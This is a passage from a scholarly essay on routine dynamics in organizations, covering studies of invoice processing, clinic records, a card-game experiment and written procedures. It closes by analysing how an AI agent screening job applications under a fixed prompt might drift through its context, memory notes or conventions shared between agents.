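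A test on thousands of records can therefore detect quite small changes. It also doesn't distinguish a change that accumulates from one that reverses. If the share of queried invoices rose from 10% to 15% and then fell back, the process would not be stationary, but it would not have drifted. The study is good evidence that the way people processed invoices changed within five months, but weaker evidence that later changes built on earlier ones.

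The same three researchers had already compared invoice processing in four Norwegian organizations in *Comparing Organizational Routines as Recurrent Patterns of Action* (2010). The organizations used the same technology for the same task, yet their patterns of action differed significantly. We would expect this if each routine's history mattered, but the organizations may also have had different staff and suppliers from the start.

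### Two years of clinic records

Pentland, Vaast and Wolf (2020), in *Theorizing Process Dynamics with Directed Graphs*, studied a longer period, using the electronic records of four dermatology clinics at the University of Rochester Medical Center for 2016 and 2017. The records covered more than 57,000 visits and over 7.5 million logged events, such as a nurse checking a patient in or opening a list of medications. An average visit produced 133 events.

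The hundreds of sequences in the invoice study do not by themselves show that the routine changed, because a fixed network of actions can produce thousands of different paths. The clinic researchers therefore checked whether links between actions appeared or disappeared, and whether people started using them more or less often.

The researchers counted how often each event occurred in each clinic on each day, and how often each event directly followed another. They then compared every day with a fixed reference day, and every five days with the previous five at the same clinic. Their measure, cosine similarity, is close to one when two sets of counts have nearly the same proportions and close to zero when they have little in common.

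The records changed abruptly in all four clinics on 7 June 2016, 1 September 2016, 15 April 2017 and 1 September 2017. Between these dates, the process hardly changed. Neither the clinical staff nor the analysts who looked after the software were aware of the changes. The researchers ruled out software upgrades, staff turnover and a different mix of patients before they found the causes. In June 2016, the hospital had added controls on access to psychiatric records, which dermatologists rarely need. The other three dates marked the start or end of flu season, when staff asked every patient about vaccination.

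The records start in January 2016, so the end of that winter's flu season should have produced another change in April 2016, but Pentland and colleagues don't list one. Perhaps the clinics only began to record vaccinations this way in September 2016. If so, the first of the three changes came from a new requirement, which would still be an outside cause.

All the abrupt changes therefore came from outside, although the people closest to the work thought nothing had changed. This should make us less confident about the invoice study. A researcher who had only the clinics' records for July to November 2016 would have found a significant change in the process and no apparent intervention. Invoice processing may also be seasonal, for instance around the end of a budget year, and five months is too short to recognize an annual cycle.

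The two studies may also disagree less than they seem to. The invoice researchers tested whether the process had changed more than chance would explain, while the clinic researchers looked for large changes in similarity. A significance test on the clinic's 57,000 visits might well find small changes within the months that look stable.

Cosine similarity gives most weight to frequent events. If staff took one step 900 times and another 100 times one day, and took only the first step the next day, the similarity between the two days would still be 0.994. A gradual change in an uncommon step could easily go unnoticed. Pentland and colleagues mention that the sequence of events also changed gradually in some periods, but they explain only the abrupt changes. Any drift in the clinics' routines would probably be found in the periods of gradual change.

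An electronic record can also change when the routine does not. The psychiatric controls altered the log of every later visit, while the dermatologists worked as before. A doctor could also gradually spend less time listening to patients without any sign in the record. But the clinics' records returned to their earlier form when flu season ended in 2017, and outside flu season they looked stable from year to year. This is fairly good evidence that people can perform a routine tens of thousands of times without much drift in the part of it that software records.

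### Keeping a routine that no longer fits

Michael Cohen and Paul Bacdayan studied persistence in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory*. Pairs of people played a card game called Target the Two, in which they had to cooperate without talking. Egidi and Narduzzo describe the rules and a later version of the experiment in *The emergence of path-dependent behaviors in cooperative contexts*.

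The deck has six cards: a two, a three and a four in each of two colours. Two players each hold one card. The other four lie on the board, one face up on a target, one face up beside it, and two face down. The players take turns to swap their card for one on the board, or pass, until one of them puts the red two on the target. One player may swap with the target card only if the colours match, and the other only if the numbers match. Every move costs the pair money, and they have forty minutes to play up to forty hands.

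Cohen and Bacdayan found that the pairs became faster and more reliable as they repeated the same sequences of moves. The median pair used one particular sequence to solve more than a quarter of its hands. But pairs that used this sequence more often tended to need more moves over the whole session.

Egidi and Narduzzo tested whether what players learned first would affect what they did later. If the black four is on the target, for example, a pair can finish in two main ways. The player who must match colour can replace the four with the black two, which the partner then replaces with the red two. Or the player who must match number can put down the red four, which the partner then replaces with the red two. Which way is quicker depends on where the cards are. The experimenters trained one group on hands that favoured the first way and another on hands that favoured the second, then gave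 both groups the same random hands.

Each group continued to use its own way more often than the other group did. In both groups, some pairs played all the remaining hands the same way, even when it suited a hand badly. The two groups now had the same task and incentives, so their different histories explain why they played differently. The experiment comes close to separating the effect of a routine's history from that of outside pressure, except that the experimenters created the initial difference themselves. It shows that people can preserve an early difference, but not that a tiny accidental difference will grow into a large one.

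The rigid pairs could benefit from their rigidity. When a player swaps with the face-up card beside the target, the partner may not know whether the player wanted that card or wanted to reveal the card just put down. A pair that always plays the same way doesn't have this problem. Egidi and Narduzzo suggest that such a pair may even do better in ambiguous situations than players who try to use all the available information.

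The game also shows that studying sequences alone can be misleading. Players who strictly follow one strategy make different moves depending on the deal, because the cards they need are in different places. An observer who compared only the moves might think that these players were improvising. Similarly, if the mix of invoices changed from month to month, the sequences could change even though the clerks handled each kind of invoice exactly as before. Unusual sequences were not associated with large invoices or unusual vendors, which makes this explanation less likely, but invoices differ in many other ways.

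### Persistence with new people and varied performances

The card players kept their routines partly because the same two people stayed at the table. Birnholtz, Cohen and Hoch (2007), in *Organizational Character*, studied a harder case, a summer camp, Camp Poplar Grove, that regenerated its character with a largely new staff. They describe a "paradox of the (n)ever changing world", in which every performance is different or everything is the same, depending on the point of view. The title of the invoice study echoes this phrase.

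New staff can make a routine drift, but the camp example suggests that their errors need not accumulate, at least if enough people or surroundings remain to correct them. However, "character" is a broad term, and a camp could feel like the same place to everyone even after the staff had gradually changed how they put children to bed or organized a canoe trip.

Howard-Grenville's study of a high-tech manufacturer examines one routine that persisted through varied performances because it was embedded in other structures of the organization. If people can adapt a routine without disturbing the arrangements that depend on it, they may have little reason to change its general pattern and several reasons to keep it.

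### What holds a pattern in place

Procedural memory explains some of this persistence. Cohen (2012), in *Perceiving and Remembering Routine Action*, repeats Herbert Simon's argument that if routines were only people's best responses to their circumstances, they would change as soon as the circumstances did, and nobody would complain about resistance to change. Cohen thinks that routines depend on the psychological processes behind habit, so they fade slowly, and a superficially familiar situation can trigger the wrong action. Cohen gives an example from the Cuban missile crisis, when a shipload of Russian soldiers arrived in Havana dressed as civilians to avoid detection, then formed neat ranks on the dock and marched away.

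A participant's habits also fit those of other participants. Experienced players in the card game prepared their next card while waiting for their partner to make the expected move. This saves time but makes an unexpected move more disruptive. Routines depend on one another in a similar way. *Dynamics of Interrelated Routines* describes how dividing work into separate routines creates a coordination problem where they meet. For example, if the accounting office changes the order in which it checks invoices, the purchasing office may receive questions before it has the papers to answer them. The purchasing office will probably complain, and the accounting office may go back to its old order.

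Power can also keep a pattern stable. Geiger and Schröder (2014) point out in *Ever-Changing Routines?* that organizations can punish people who break rules. Following James March and others, they also describe rules as provisional answers to continuing contests. This resembles Nelson and Winter's idea of a routine as a truce that a proposal for change might break.

These forces resist some changes more than others. Fear of reopening a quarrel discourages people from proposing a new rule, but it may not stop them from quietly skipping a step that neither side watches. People are punished for departing from a routine only if somebody notices and objects. Other departments will complain about a change that disrupts their work, but not about one that has no visible effect on them. The AWACS crews' missing handover, for example, made no difference to anybody else on ordinary days. The forces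 that make a routine stable may therefore direct its drift towards steps whose importance is hard to see.

Procedural memory can preserve a departure from a routine as well as the original routine. People who have learned to leave out a step may forget that habit as slowly as any other. Procedural memory therefore makes a pattern hard to change quickly, but it does not ensure that people will return to an earlier one.

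### The dispute over rigidity

Geiger and Schröder argue that research on routine dynamics overemphasizes change. They compare a routine to brushing one's teeth, where a person may begin on the left one day and on the right the next, or brush a little faster, without altering the overall routine. Brushing one's teeth is strictly speaking an individual habit, but the point also applies to group routines. An observer who looks closely enough will find small differences everywhere, and most of them may not matter.

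Their own account begins with rules, which they define as expectations about how people ought to behave. A rule remains valid when somebody breaks it, just as a speed limit does not disappear when a driver exceeds it. What happens next depends on how the organization responds:

- If people notice the violation and consider it unacceptable, they can punish it and reinforce the rule.
- If they consider it a good response to new circumstances, they can change the rule deliberately.
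- If they overlook it, whether on purpose or because it is too small to notice, the routine may drift.

This improves on the four-step argument for endogenous change by specifying what can happen between a variation and its retention. Geiger and Schröder also accept that drift occurs, and warn that people may notice it only when it is too late to reverse. They therefore disagree with Feldman and Pentland more about how readily a new performance changes a routine than about whether it ever does.

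Part of Geiger and Schröder's argument depends on defining a routine by its underlying rule. Organizations sometimes tolerate rule-breaking because it helps people get the work done. Geiger and Schröder say that the general routine has not changed in such cases, because the rule remains the same. Routine dynamics compares a routine with its earlier pattern, and by that measure it may have changed a great deal. An official rule can remain valid for years while people learn and teach a different way of working.

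Geiger and Schröder also write that in the invoice research "not a single invoice was processed in a similar manner". This overstates the evidence they criticize. Pentland, Hærem and Hillison reported hundreds of unique patterns, but many invoices could still have followed the same one. Geiger and Schröder's paper is conceptual and does not measure how often organizations punish, adopt or overlook violations, so it cannot show that rigidity is more common than drift.

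Kesting (2023) argues in *(Ex)Change of Routines* that routines are flexible in small steps but rigid towards radical change. This is because people acquire specific knowledge by repeating an action, and a practised team can adjust what it already knows how to do much more easily than replace it. Kesting therefore distinguishes the deliberate exchange of one routine for another from adaptation, problem fixing and the gradual expansion of a routine. This view fits the card game, where players quickly improved one strategy but some never took up the other. The view leaves open whether small steps can eventually add up to a radical change. Pentland and colleagues' simulations suggest that they can, but the clinics provide no clear example.

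A second dispute concerns the older theories. Feldman and Pentland wrote in 2003 that March and Simon associated agency with the person who writes a performance program but not with those who carry it out. Koumakhov and Daoud (2017), in *Routine and reflexivity*, reject this kind of reading, which they call the "mindlessness claim". They argue that Simon's rules are mental structures, which people interpret with varying degrees of freedom, and that he rarely used the word "routine". They also find it odd to attribute a theory of mindless behaviour to Simon, a founder of cognitive psychology.

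*Organizations* gives both sides some support. March and Simon define routinized activity by "a fixed response to defined stimuli". But they also call activities routinized when people no longer search for alternatives and still have to choose by a systematic calculation. Someone making that calculation is hardly mindless, though the calculation is fixed.

Koumakhov and Daoud return the accusation, arguing that routine dynamics is closer to behaviourism than Simon ever was. They think that defining routines as having both an ostensive and a performative aspect confuses what is in people's minds with what they do. They also complain that the approach has no explicit model of how people think, and that its later work replaces people with "actants", a term that covers both humans and software. The criticism applies better to Pentland's networks of actions than to Feldman's housing study, in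 which she reports a good deal about what building directors wanted and why.

This dispute affects what counts as evidence against the older view. If Simon expected people to apply a stable rule flexibly, then varied performances are consistent with his view, including the changing sequences of moves by card players who follow one strategy. Only evidence that the rule itself changed through use would favour the newer theory.

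Defenders of routine dynamics can reply that they never claimed routines always change. Feldman and colleagues wrote in 2016 that the internal dynamics of routines contribute "to both stability and change", and the 2003 paper had also included stability. Pentland's clinic study, which seeks to explain both, reported months of stability and attributed every abrupt change to outside causes.

The reply fairly represents the theory's more careful statements, but the critics' complaint has some basis. Feldman titled her first article on the subject *Organizational Routines as a Source of Continuous Change* and described expanding and striving as potentially endless. Also, if the same process produces both stable and changing routines, neither outcome can count against the theory unless it predicts which to expect. Knowing who notices a departure from the routine, who suffers from it and who can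 punish it would help make such predictions.

### How much of the change came from within

These studies can't show what share of change in routines is endogenous, because the routines were not a random sample and each study measured change differently. The card players had to form a routine from nothing in less than an hour. The invoice and clinic studies come closest to continuous observation of an ordinary routine, but their results support different conclusions.

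The invoice study provides better evidence of endogenous change. The sequences changed, the researchers found no outside intervention, and the participants' experience was associated with unusual sequences. The researchers classify experience as an endogenous factor, which makes more sense if people acquired it by processing these invoices than if a new clerk brought it from another firm. Even on a generous reading, the study shows that the sequences changed over five months, but not whether the changes accumulated.

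None of the large changes in the clinics was endogenous, and any gradual change was small by the researchers' measure. A researcher could look for drift more directly in the same records by removing the events connected with flu season and psychiatric access, then checking whether the remaining sequences moved further from their starting point each month. Interviews would still be needed to show whether any such movement reflected a change in how people worked or only in what the software recorded.

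From this evidence, it seems reasonable to believe that routines can change from within, but not to assume that a frequently repeated routine is doing so. The largest and most sudden changes in the logs are probably the least likely to come from within. Slow changes in steps that nobody else depends on are more likely to, but participants are least likely to report these changes, and summary measures can most easily miss them.

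## What written procedures and software do to drift

Organizations often write a routine down to prevent slow, unintended changes. Researchers in routine dynamics have mostly doubted that a routine will stay the same just because its text does, though they disagree about how much a text can affect a routine.

In 2005, Pentland and Feldman placed artifacts outside the routine, distinguishing them from the ostensive aspect. Gao and Yang (2023) summarize this position in *Identifying the Impact of Artifacts-Based Exploration and Exploitation on Routines’ Formation Dynamics*, writing that artifacts can codify, prescribe, enable or constrain both the pattern and the performances. But artifacts are not part of the cycle in which the pattern guides performances and performances recreate the pattern.

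D'Adderio (2011), in *Artifacts at the centre of routines*, describes two comparisons that follow from the 2005 position. Comparing a written rule with the pattern shows how far the two have diverged, and comparing the rule with the performances shows how much control the organization has. If a checklist requires both roommates to attend a room inspection but the staff think one is enough, the rule and the pattern have diverged. If the staff still bring in both roommates nine times out of ten because their director is watching, the organization has a good deal of control. An observer would have to repeat the comparisons over time to find out whether either gap is growing.

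In 2008, Pentland and Feldman warned against designing things in the hope of getting patterns of action. Gao and Yang explain this partly by people's ability to reinterpret or change the guidance they receive. For example, a manager who wants interviewers to judge candidates consistently may issue a scoring form. The interviewers might choose a candidate first and then fill in scores to justify the choice, so the forms would look consistent even if the judgments behind them weren't. A new form may therefore not work as intended, but it may still affect the routine. Interviewers who have to invent a score for "teamwork" may start asking candidates about it.

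### Bringing artifacts into the cycle

D'Adderio argues that earlier theories treated artifacts either as so rigid that people couldn't avoid following them or as so flexible that they had little effect. She thinks researchers neglected artifacts after 2000 because they wanted to show that people actively shape routines, and written rules seemed to imply mindless repetition. Some earlier authors had taken artifacts more seriously. Nelson and Winter described them as an external memory, and in a 1996 discussion among routines scholars, Warglien argued that stable routines depend partly on people following explicit instructions in a carefully designed environment.

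D'Adderio's revision treats artifacts as part of the routine. They shape how people perform it, and people change them as they use them. She also writes that artifacts can be the "glue" that holds a pattern together, a role that Feldman and Pentland gave to participants' understanding in 2003. The field has moved some way towards her position. Slides for a 2014 conference session that Feldman chaired list a material aspect, which includes equipment and written rules, alongside the ostensive and performative aspects. Sele and Grand (2016), in *Unpacking the Dynamics of Ecologies of Routines*, later built on D'Adderio's work to study how routines interact.

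Whether artifacts belong to a routine affects which changes count as endogenous. If a handbook is outside the routine, any change that a new edition causes is not endogenous, even if staff wrote the edition in response to last year's problems. Such an edition can be part of the routine's own development only if the handbook is inside. D'Adderio's view therefore fits the building director's damage inventory better, since that form grew out of earlier inspections and then changed later ones.

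### Framing, overflowing and reframing

*The performativity of routines* (D'Adderio, 2008) bases its account on observations of the "engineering freeze" at a leading car manufacturer. A freeze is the point after which engineers are supposed to stop changing a design, so that others can rely on it. Official plans usually show one freeze for the whole product. In practice, engineers have to freeze some parts earlier, because those parts take a long time to obtain or because engineers need their dimensions to design other parts. A rule with a single date therefore leaves much for people to work out.

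D'Adderio describes formal rules and performances as interacting in a repeated cycle. In framing, a rule or a piece of software narrows the options that people consider. In overflowing, people act in ways the rule did not provide for. In reframing, the rule and the practice come closer together again. The cycle can restart because no rule covers everything.

Suppose the procedure for a design freeze sets a date, and the design software locks all drawings on that day. A week later, an engineer discovers that a bracket blocks a cable. She cannot edit the drawing, so she sends the toolmaker a sketch, and other engineers soon do the same. When managers find that the finished parts no longer match the drawings, they can forbid sketches and make everyone wait for the next official revision, or they can add an emergency change form to the procedure, which makes the sketch an approved step.

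Both responses make the rule and the practice match again, so both would count as reframing. But the ban reverses the change in practice, while the new form makes it official. An observer therefore can't tell whether a routine has drifted without knowing whether the rule or the practice changed to match the other.

### From describing to prescribing

D'Adderio places actual rules somewhere between mere descriptions of a routine, which have no effect unless people choose to use them, and full prescriptions, which determine what people do. D'Adderio rejects both extremes as general accounts of artifacts.

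She takes this middle position from actor-network theory, which Latour and others developed to study how people and things act together. Realists about technology hold that an artifact has fixed properties that constrain its users. Social constructivists hold that its effects depend on how different groups interpret it. In actor-network theory, an artifact's properties are real but depend on the network of people and things around it. For example, a locked drawing stops an engineer from editing it, but the design can still change if the toolmaker is willing to work from a sketch.

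How strongly a rule prescribes therefore depends on more than its wording. "Two people must interview every candidate" may have little effect as a sentence in a handbook. It has more effect on a form with two signature boxes, and more still in software that won't produce an offer letter until two interviewers have logged in. D'Adderio notes that delegating a rule to machines or software can increase an organization's control and tends to make the rule more durable. But she writes that people "ultimately decide whether, how and when to abide by, work around or altogether reject" the guidance in artifacts.

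A text can also become more prescriptive over time, even if nobody edits it. An office might draw a flowchart to show newcomers how it handles invoices. If an auditor later uses the flowchart to check the office's work, the staff may start following it much more closely. If the auditor leaves and nobody replaces her, the flowchart may go back to being a description of the work, and that description may eventually become inaccurate.

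D'Adderio adds that written procedures are shaped by the people who made and used them. In the housing department, for example, the official hiring process reflected the administrators' preference for uniform staff more than the directors' preference for varied teams. Stricter enforcement would have made the halls more alike by imposing the administrators' version of the routine.

### Three ways a fixed text can relate to drift

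People may ignore a written procedure when they learn the routine from one another, can finish the work without consulting the document, and face no consequences for departing from it. The procedure then has no effect on how the routine drifts.

A written procedure can influence people who don't carry out its steps. The clerk in Suchman's accounting office departed from the seven-step procedure, but she used it to work out which document was missing. The title of Booth's (2020) dissertation, *Nobody Follows the Process Anyway*, is therefore compatible with its subtitle, which refers to how written representations "shape" performances. To show that a text has no influence, a researcher would need to find that people neither follow it nor use it to decide what is wrong or what to do next.

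A text can also pull practice back towards it, but only if people consult it, or somebody enforces it, often enough to undo departures before they become normal. Take again staff who copy the previous performance and have a 5% chance of departing from it each time. Suppose nobody returns to the original rule by accident, but a supervisor brings everyone back to it after every twentieth performance. The chance that a performance follows the rule is 95% just after a check and falls to 36% just before the next one, and averages about 61%. If the supervisor checks after every fifth performance, the average is about 86%. Both averages stay the same however many years the routine continues. Occasional checks may therefore leave many departures in place, but they stop them from accumulating without limit.

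This works only for matters that the text specifies. A checklist can remind a staff member to bring in the second roommate, but it probably won't stop her from gradually becoming less friendly. Managers face a similar limit when they want to copy a successful routine at another site. D'Adderio cites earlier work in which people write the routine down as a flowchart, and staff at the new site have to translate this general description into practice, which creates a new routine adapted to its surroundings. One text can support several ways of working, and a routine could drift among them without anyone breaking a rule.

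To prevent drift, the words of a procedure also have to keep their meaning. If a checklist tells staff to charge for "serious" damage, they may compare each scratch with the ones they excused last year and become more lenient, even if they consult the checklist before every inspection. The NASA reviews before the Challenger accident show how serious this problem can be. Frequent consultation therefore protects a routine much better when the rule requires something definite, such as two signatures, than when it requires a judgment.

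Finally, people may rewrite a text to match their practice. This happens when someone with authority over the text notices that the two differ and trusts the practice more than the rule, or at least finds the rule easier to change. The text then stays fixed only between revisions, and successive editions record the drift. This record is usually late and incomplete, because an editor includes only the changes she knows about and is willing to approve.

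Rewriting a checklist to match the new practice can make drift harder to reverse. Once the checklist requires only one roommate, a supervisor who enforces it will bring staff back to the new practice, and a newcomer will have no reason to think there was ever another. An editor decides on each small revision but may never compare the tenth edition with the first, so the total change can still be drift.

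These possibilities resemble Geiger and Schröder's three responses to rule-breaking, but a text can also correct practice without anyone noticing a violation, as when a new employee reads the checklist and follows it. Staff may treat parts of the same document differently. They might look up the repair charges every time, ignore the rule about roommates, and update the furniture list whenever the department buys new desks.

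### A simulation with unchanging artifacts

Gao and Yang simulated a group whose members repeatedly perform a routine while the artifacts stay the same. Most of their experiments used ten agents, which represent people, with eight actions each. Each action can be done in two ways, so an agent can do its whole job in 2⁸, or 256, ways. The model extends the NK model that Liu used by letting the value of an action also depend, in some versions, on what another agent does.

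An agent under competitive pressure, such as one doing worse than its neighbours, changes one action at random and keeps the change if its results improve. Gao and Yang call this exploitation and associate it with process rules, which specify how to do a task from beginning to end. If this fails, the agent copies part of another agent's way of working and keeps the copied part if its results improve. They call this exploration and associate it with goal rules, which set limits but let people find their own methods.

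The study measured the group's average performance and how similar the agents' actions were. Exploitation alone generally produced better performance and more similar actions than exploration alone, but took longer to settle. Using both worked best. When actions depended more on one another, the agents behaved less alike, but the group tended to perform better.

When actions were loosely connected and agents could use both kinds of search, a group with one central member did better than one in which everyone communicated with everyone else. The reverse was true when actions were tightly connected. Gao and Yang also gave agents a 1% chance of failing to copy an action. These errors did not destabilize the routine, and they improved the results by giving agents new combinations to try.

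The agents therefore changed how they worked even though the artifacts stayed the same. But this looks more like learning than open-ended drift, because an agent adopts only changes that improve its results, a restriction that Liu's basic model did not have. An agent whose results don't depend on other agents can never return to a way of working it has abandoned, so it can change at most 255 times. Neither is guaranteed when agents' results depend on each other, because one agent's improvement can make another's results worse.

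Gao and Yang's model can't show whether a fixed text keeps practice close to it, since the agents have no text to consult. Artifacts enter only through the available options and the two kinds of search. The model measures similarity by comparing agents with one another, so a group whose members had all abandoned a procedure would score as high as one whose members all followed it. Gao and Yang acknowledge that they did not test the model against empirical data, and that their agents cannot record what they learn in new artifacts, which excludes the case where people rewrite the rules.

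Gao and Yang recommend detailed rules for loosely connected tasks and more open, goal-oriented rules for tightly connected ones. The more open rules seem risky where mistakes are rare and serious. Their agents find out immediately whether a change helps, but the AWACS crews over northern Iraq could omit a handover for a long time before the omission mattered.

### When software performs part of the routine

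A printed rule works only when somebody reads or enforces it, while software can apply a rule every time. If a program blocks any job offer that lacks two interviewers' names, nobody can get into the habit of leaving one out. Software therefore strongly restrains drift in the steps it controls. But a manager in a hurry can enter the name of a colleague who never met the candidate. If others copy her, the routine will have drifted to one interviewer while every record shows two. D'Adderio observes that artifacts can make actions visible or hide them, and this program would do both by recording the names and concealing the missing interview.

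Software also changes in response to the people who use it. Paul Leonardi studied engineers at an American car company who were developing and using a new computer simulation for designing cars. They chose to reorganize their work as they used it, which led to further changes in the software. In Leonardi's account, technology and work gradually interlock, and people later call some of the resulting changes "technological" and others "organizational". He also wants to explain why people come to believe the changes were inevitable. If he is right, participants may blame or credit the software for changes that partly began with their own choices.

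His case supports D'Adderio's claim that artifacts and performances shape each other. It also suggests that a study that begins when an organization installs its software may start too late. Gao and Yang argue that researchers should study the development and use of artifacts together, drawing on Glaser's *Design performances* (2017), a paper on how organizations inscribe artifacts to change routines.

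Some software can also let a routine's past performances change later ones without anyone rewriting the program. Suppose a department always invites the twenty applicants a program ranks highest. If the program gives fixed points for qualifications and experience, last year's hires do not affect this year's scores. If it ranks applicants by their resemblance to past hires, each new hire slightly changes the standard for the next round. After several years, the department might be inviting quite different people, although the written rule is still "invite the top twenty" and nobody has changed the code. To find the drift, an auditor would have to examine the stored records of past hires as well as the rule and the code.

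## What could serve as the pattern in an AI agent with a fixed prompt

An AI agent that screens applications under a fixed system prompt may have no records of earlier rounds, unlike a program that ranks applicants by their resemblance to past hires. The agent's prompt in the earlier example lists five requirements but doesn't cover an applicant who misses one. If the agent treats such applicants differently after a thousand applications, and nobody has edited the prompt, something else must have carried the change from one application to the next.

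### Organization research on AI in routines

Organization researchers who apply routine dynamics to AI have mostly studied people who use it. Chu, Baxter and Liu (2025), in *Exploring the Impacts of Generative AI on Artistic Innovation Routines*, followed a Chinese show producer that decided in March 2023 to use generative AI throughout the firm. They observed 14 management meetings and held more than 30 interviews. They conclude that the ostensive sequence of creative work changed because people began to explore problems and solutions at the same time. The change resembles the damage inventory that spread through the university halls, because some designers had already used the tools with good results before management's decision. But the change also had an outside cause, the new technology.

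Juell-Skielse, Askenas and Hjalmarsson Jordanius (2025), in *Design Affordances of Generative AI in Routines*, studied deliberate redesign, in which developers build generative AI into a routine. They leave to future research how people adapt these designs by carrying them out.

Other researchers give the technology a larger role. Murray, Rhymer and Sirmon (2021), in *Humans and Technology*, discuss systems that can select actions in a routine or develop the protocols for it. An agent that decides whether to invite an applicant selects an action, and if it also writes guidance for later runs, it begins to develop the protocol. Grisold and Schneider (2023), in *Dynamics of Human-AI Delegation in Organizational Routines*, simulated a routine in which people repeatedly choose whether to delegate work to an AI system. How delegation changed over time depended on people's willingness to delegate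 and on how the system learned. The simulated system can learn, but an agent whose weights stay fixed may not.

Canhui Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, makes the closest comparison. Liu calls groups of AI agents a "partial organizational analogue". Records of the agents' work repeatedly show planning, retrieval, solving, verification and synthesis. These sequences resemble routines because the steps recur and depend on one another, but they lack the agency, memory and improvised repair of a human routine. They depend instead on things like prompts, stored data, tools and permissions. Liu compared seven ways of organizing agents on 8,000 simulated tasks, and four of them in a small number of runs with real models. The aim was to find efficient arrangements, so the study did not follow any one of them through repeated performances.

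None of these works examines an agent that carries out the same prompt repeatedly, so applying the ostensive and performative aspects to such an agent extends the theory beyond what they propose or test.

### Why the prompt is an artifact

The performative aspect is easy to identify as the agent's particular actions, such as opening one file or sending one invitation. An agent that screens 200 applications gives 200 performances, whether it screens them all in one run or starts a new run for each.

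The system prompt is an artifact, for much the same reasons as a handbook, although it may look like the ostensive aspect. If a developer writes a prompt and never runs it, the text exists but the routine does not. The prompt has more influence than most handbooks because the program normally includes it in the model's input at every step, while an employee may not open the handbook for years. This places it towards the prescriptive end of D'Adderio's range.

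The prompt leaves out much of how the agent behaves. Suppose the agent invites about six in ten of the applicants who miss one requirement, and nearly all of those who lack only a certificate. A manager could learn to rely on this regularity, but it is not in the prompt. If a rejected applicant asks for a reason, the agent may cite the missing requirement. That explanation agrees with the prompt but describes the agent's practice poorly, since the agent has invited others who missed the same requirement.

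The regularity might also disappear if the firm changed the model but kept the same prompt. In Canhui Liu's runs with real models, one arrangement passed each task through planning, solving, review and synthesis. Compared with a single agent, it raised the average quality score from 69 to 76 for two small open-source models, but lowered it from 92 to 89 for three commercial ones. Each average comes from only eight or twelve runs, so chance may explain some of this, but the model very likely made a difference.

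Feldman and colleagues use the word "assemblage" for the people and things that together give a written rule its effect. For an agent, the assemblage includes the model, the program around it, its tools, and whatever it reads besides the prompt. The pattern is then best understood as how the whole assemblage tends to handle a case, which is close to Hodgson's idea of a disposition. Whether the pattern can drift depends on which parts of the assemblage the agent's performances can change.

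### What could carry the rest of the pattern

The weights hold the agent's most durable dispositions. *Mean Articulation Machines* (McBride, 2026) attributes both the good and the bad performance of language models to their sensitivity to how often patterns occur in their training text. If this is right, an agent probably fills many gaps in its prompt with whatever was common in that text, such as the view that experience makes up for a missing certificate. It may therefore have a fairly definite way of screening applications before it reads the first one. Screening does not change the weights, so this part of the pattern stays the same until somebody retrains or replaces the model.

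The record of the run so far changes with every step. If the agent has already invited three applicants without certificates, those decisions are in the model's context when it reaches the fourth, and it may treat them as precedents. This resembles the simulations in which a routine's pattern is a history of its past performances. The influence ends with the run, or earlier if the context grows too long and the program drops or shortens the older parts.

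Persistent memory lasts longer. If the agent writes on Monday that five years' experience can replace a certificate, the note may influence every later run that reads it, until somebody deletes it. Canhui Liu warns that an error in a memory shared by several agents can become their "working reality". But memory can also help keep work coherent. In *Can LLM Agents Sustain Long-Horizon Organizational Dynamics?*, Zhu, Yue and colleagues (2026) simulated a year at an IT company and gave the agents stored records of the earlier work that each task depended on. They report that the agents behaved coherently throughout, and suggest that structured memory is a key reason. A coherent routine can still drift, because it can change a lot over time even if each step makes sense given the one before.

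Several agents working together may also develop conventions. Suppose one agent screens applications and marks doubtful ones "borderline", and a second agent writes the invitations. If the second starts inviting everyone marked "borderline", and the first then uses the word only for people it would invite, the word's meaning has changed through use. The new convention lasts only if the program saves the agents' messages or an agent writes the convention down. Agents with the same weights may also share conventions from the start, but those don't change through use.

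Canhui Liu lists "semantic drift" among the drawbacks of moving work between agents. For example, a message can lose or change its meaning on the way from a planner to a solver. If the next task starts again from the original instructions, the loss does not accumulate, so it is not drift in a routine.

### One prompt, a thousand performances

Agents easily satisfy two of the four premises in the argument for change from within: the prompt leaves cases open, and performances vary. People usually need a reason to handle the same case differently, but an agent can do so merely because the program draws its words at random. Retention is the premise that can fail, and without it there is no altered pattern to guide the next performance.

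Suppose an agent handles 1,000 applications that all miss one requirement and are otherwise equally strong. Nobody edits the prompt, and the agent starts with a 60% chance of inviting each applicant. The figures in this example are hypothetical.

If the program erases everything between applications, the chance of an invitation remains 60%, so the agent's decisions can vary but its routine cannot drift, however long it works. The agent will probably invite between 570 and 630 of the thousand. It might invite 66 of the first hundred and 55 of the last. A manager might conclude that it was getting stricter, but a gap at least that large would occur by chance more than one time in ten.

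If the program keeps the full record in the context, earlier decisions can affect later ones. A Pólya urn, a standard model in probability theory, is a simple way to represent this. The urn starts with three white balls and two black ones. For each application, someone draws a ball at random, then returns it with another of the same colour. A white ball means an invitation. The chance of an invitation starts at three in five and rises to four in six after one invitation.

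Across many copies of this agent, the average share of invitations stays at 60%, but individual copies differ. After 1,000 applications, the standard deviation between copies is about 20 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points when the program erases the record. Nearly a third of the copies will have rejected more of these equally strong applicants than they invited. The copies had the same prompt, weights and applications, so only their histories can explain the difference. The first few decisions matter most, because each new ball changes the mix in the urn less as the urn fills up.

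These results depend on how much weight past decisions carry. If the urn starts with 300 white balls and 200 black ones, the chance of an invitation is again 60% at first, but the standard deviation after 1,000 applications is under three points. The urn model also has no mechanism for returning the agent to its starting rate. If the agent handled a fixed share of applications as it would have at the start, ignoring the record, its share of invitations would eventually return towards 60%. Keeping the record therefore makes drift possible, but how far the agent drifts depends on how closely the model follows its past decisions rather than the prompt.

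Suppose the program erases the record but lets the agent edit a file of notes. After the fortieth application, the agent might write that experience can make up for a missing certificate. Later runs would start from that rule and could extend it, first to a missing degree and then to a missing language skill. No single note would explain the final standard, so this could be drift in the full sense. If only one run in 200 adds a note that relaxes the standard, and nobody removes any, the file will still contain about five such notes after 1,000 runs.

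The notes file is an artifact, like the prompt, but the agent can rewrite it during a performance, which puts it inside the cycle D'Adderio describes. An editable file doesn't have to cause drift, though. An agent that only copied the five requirements into its notes would probably reinforce them, and an agent that wrote nothing would be no different from one whose program erased everything.

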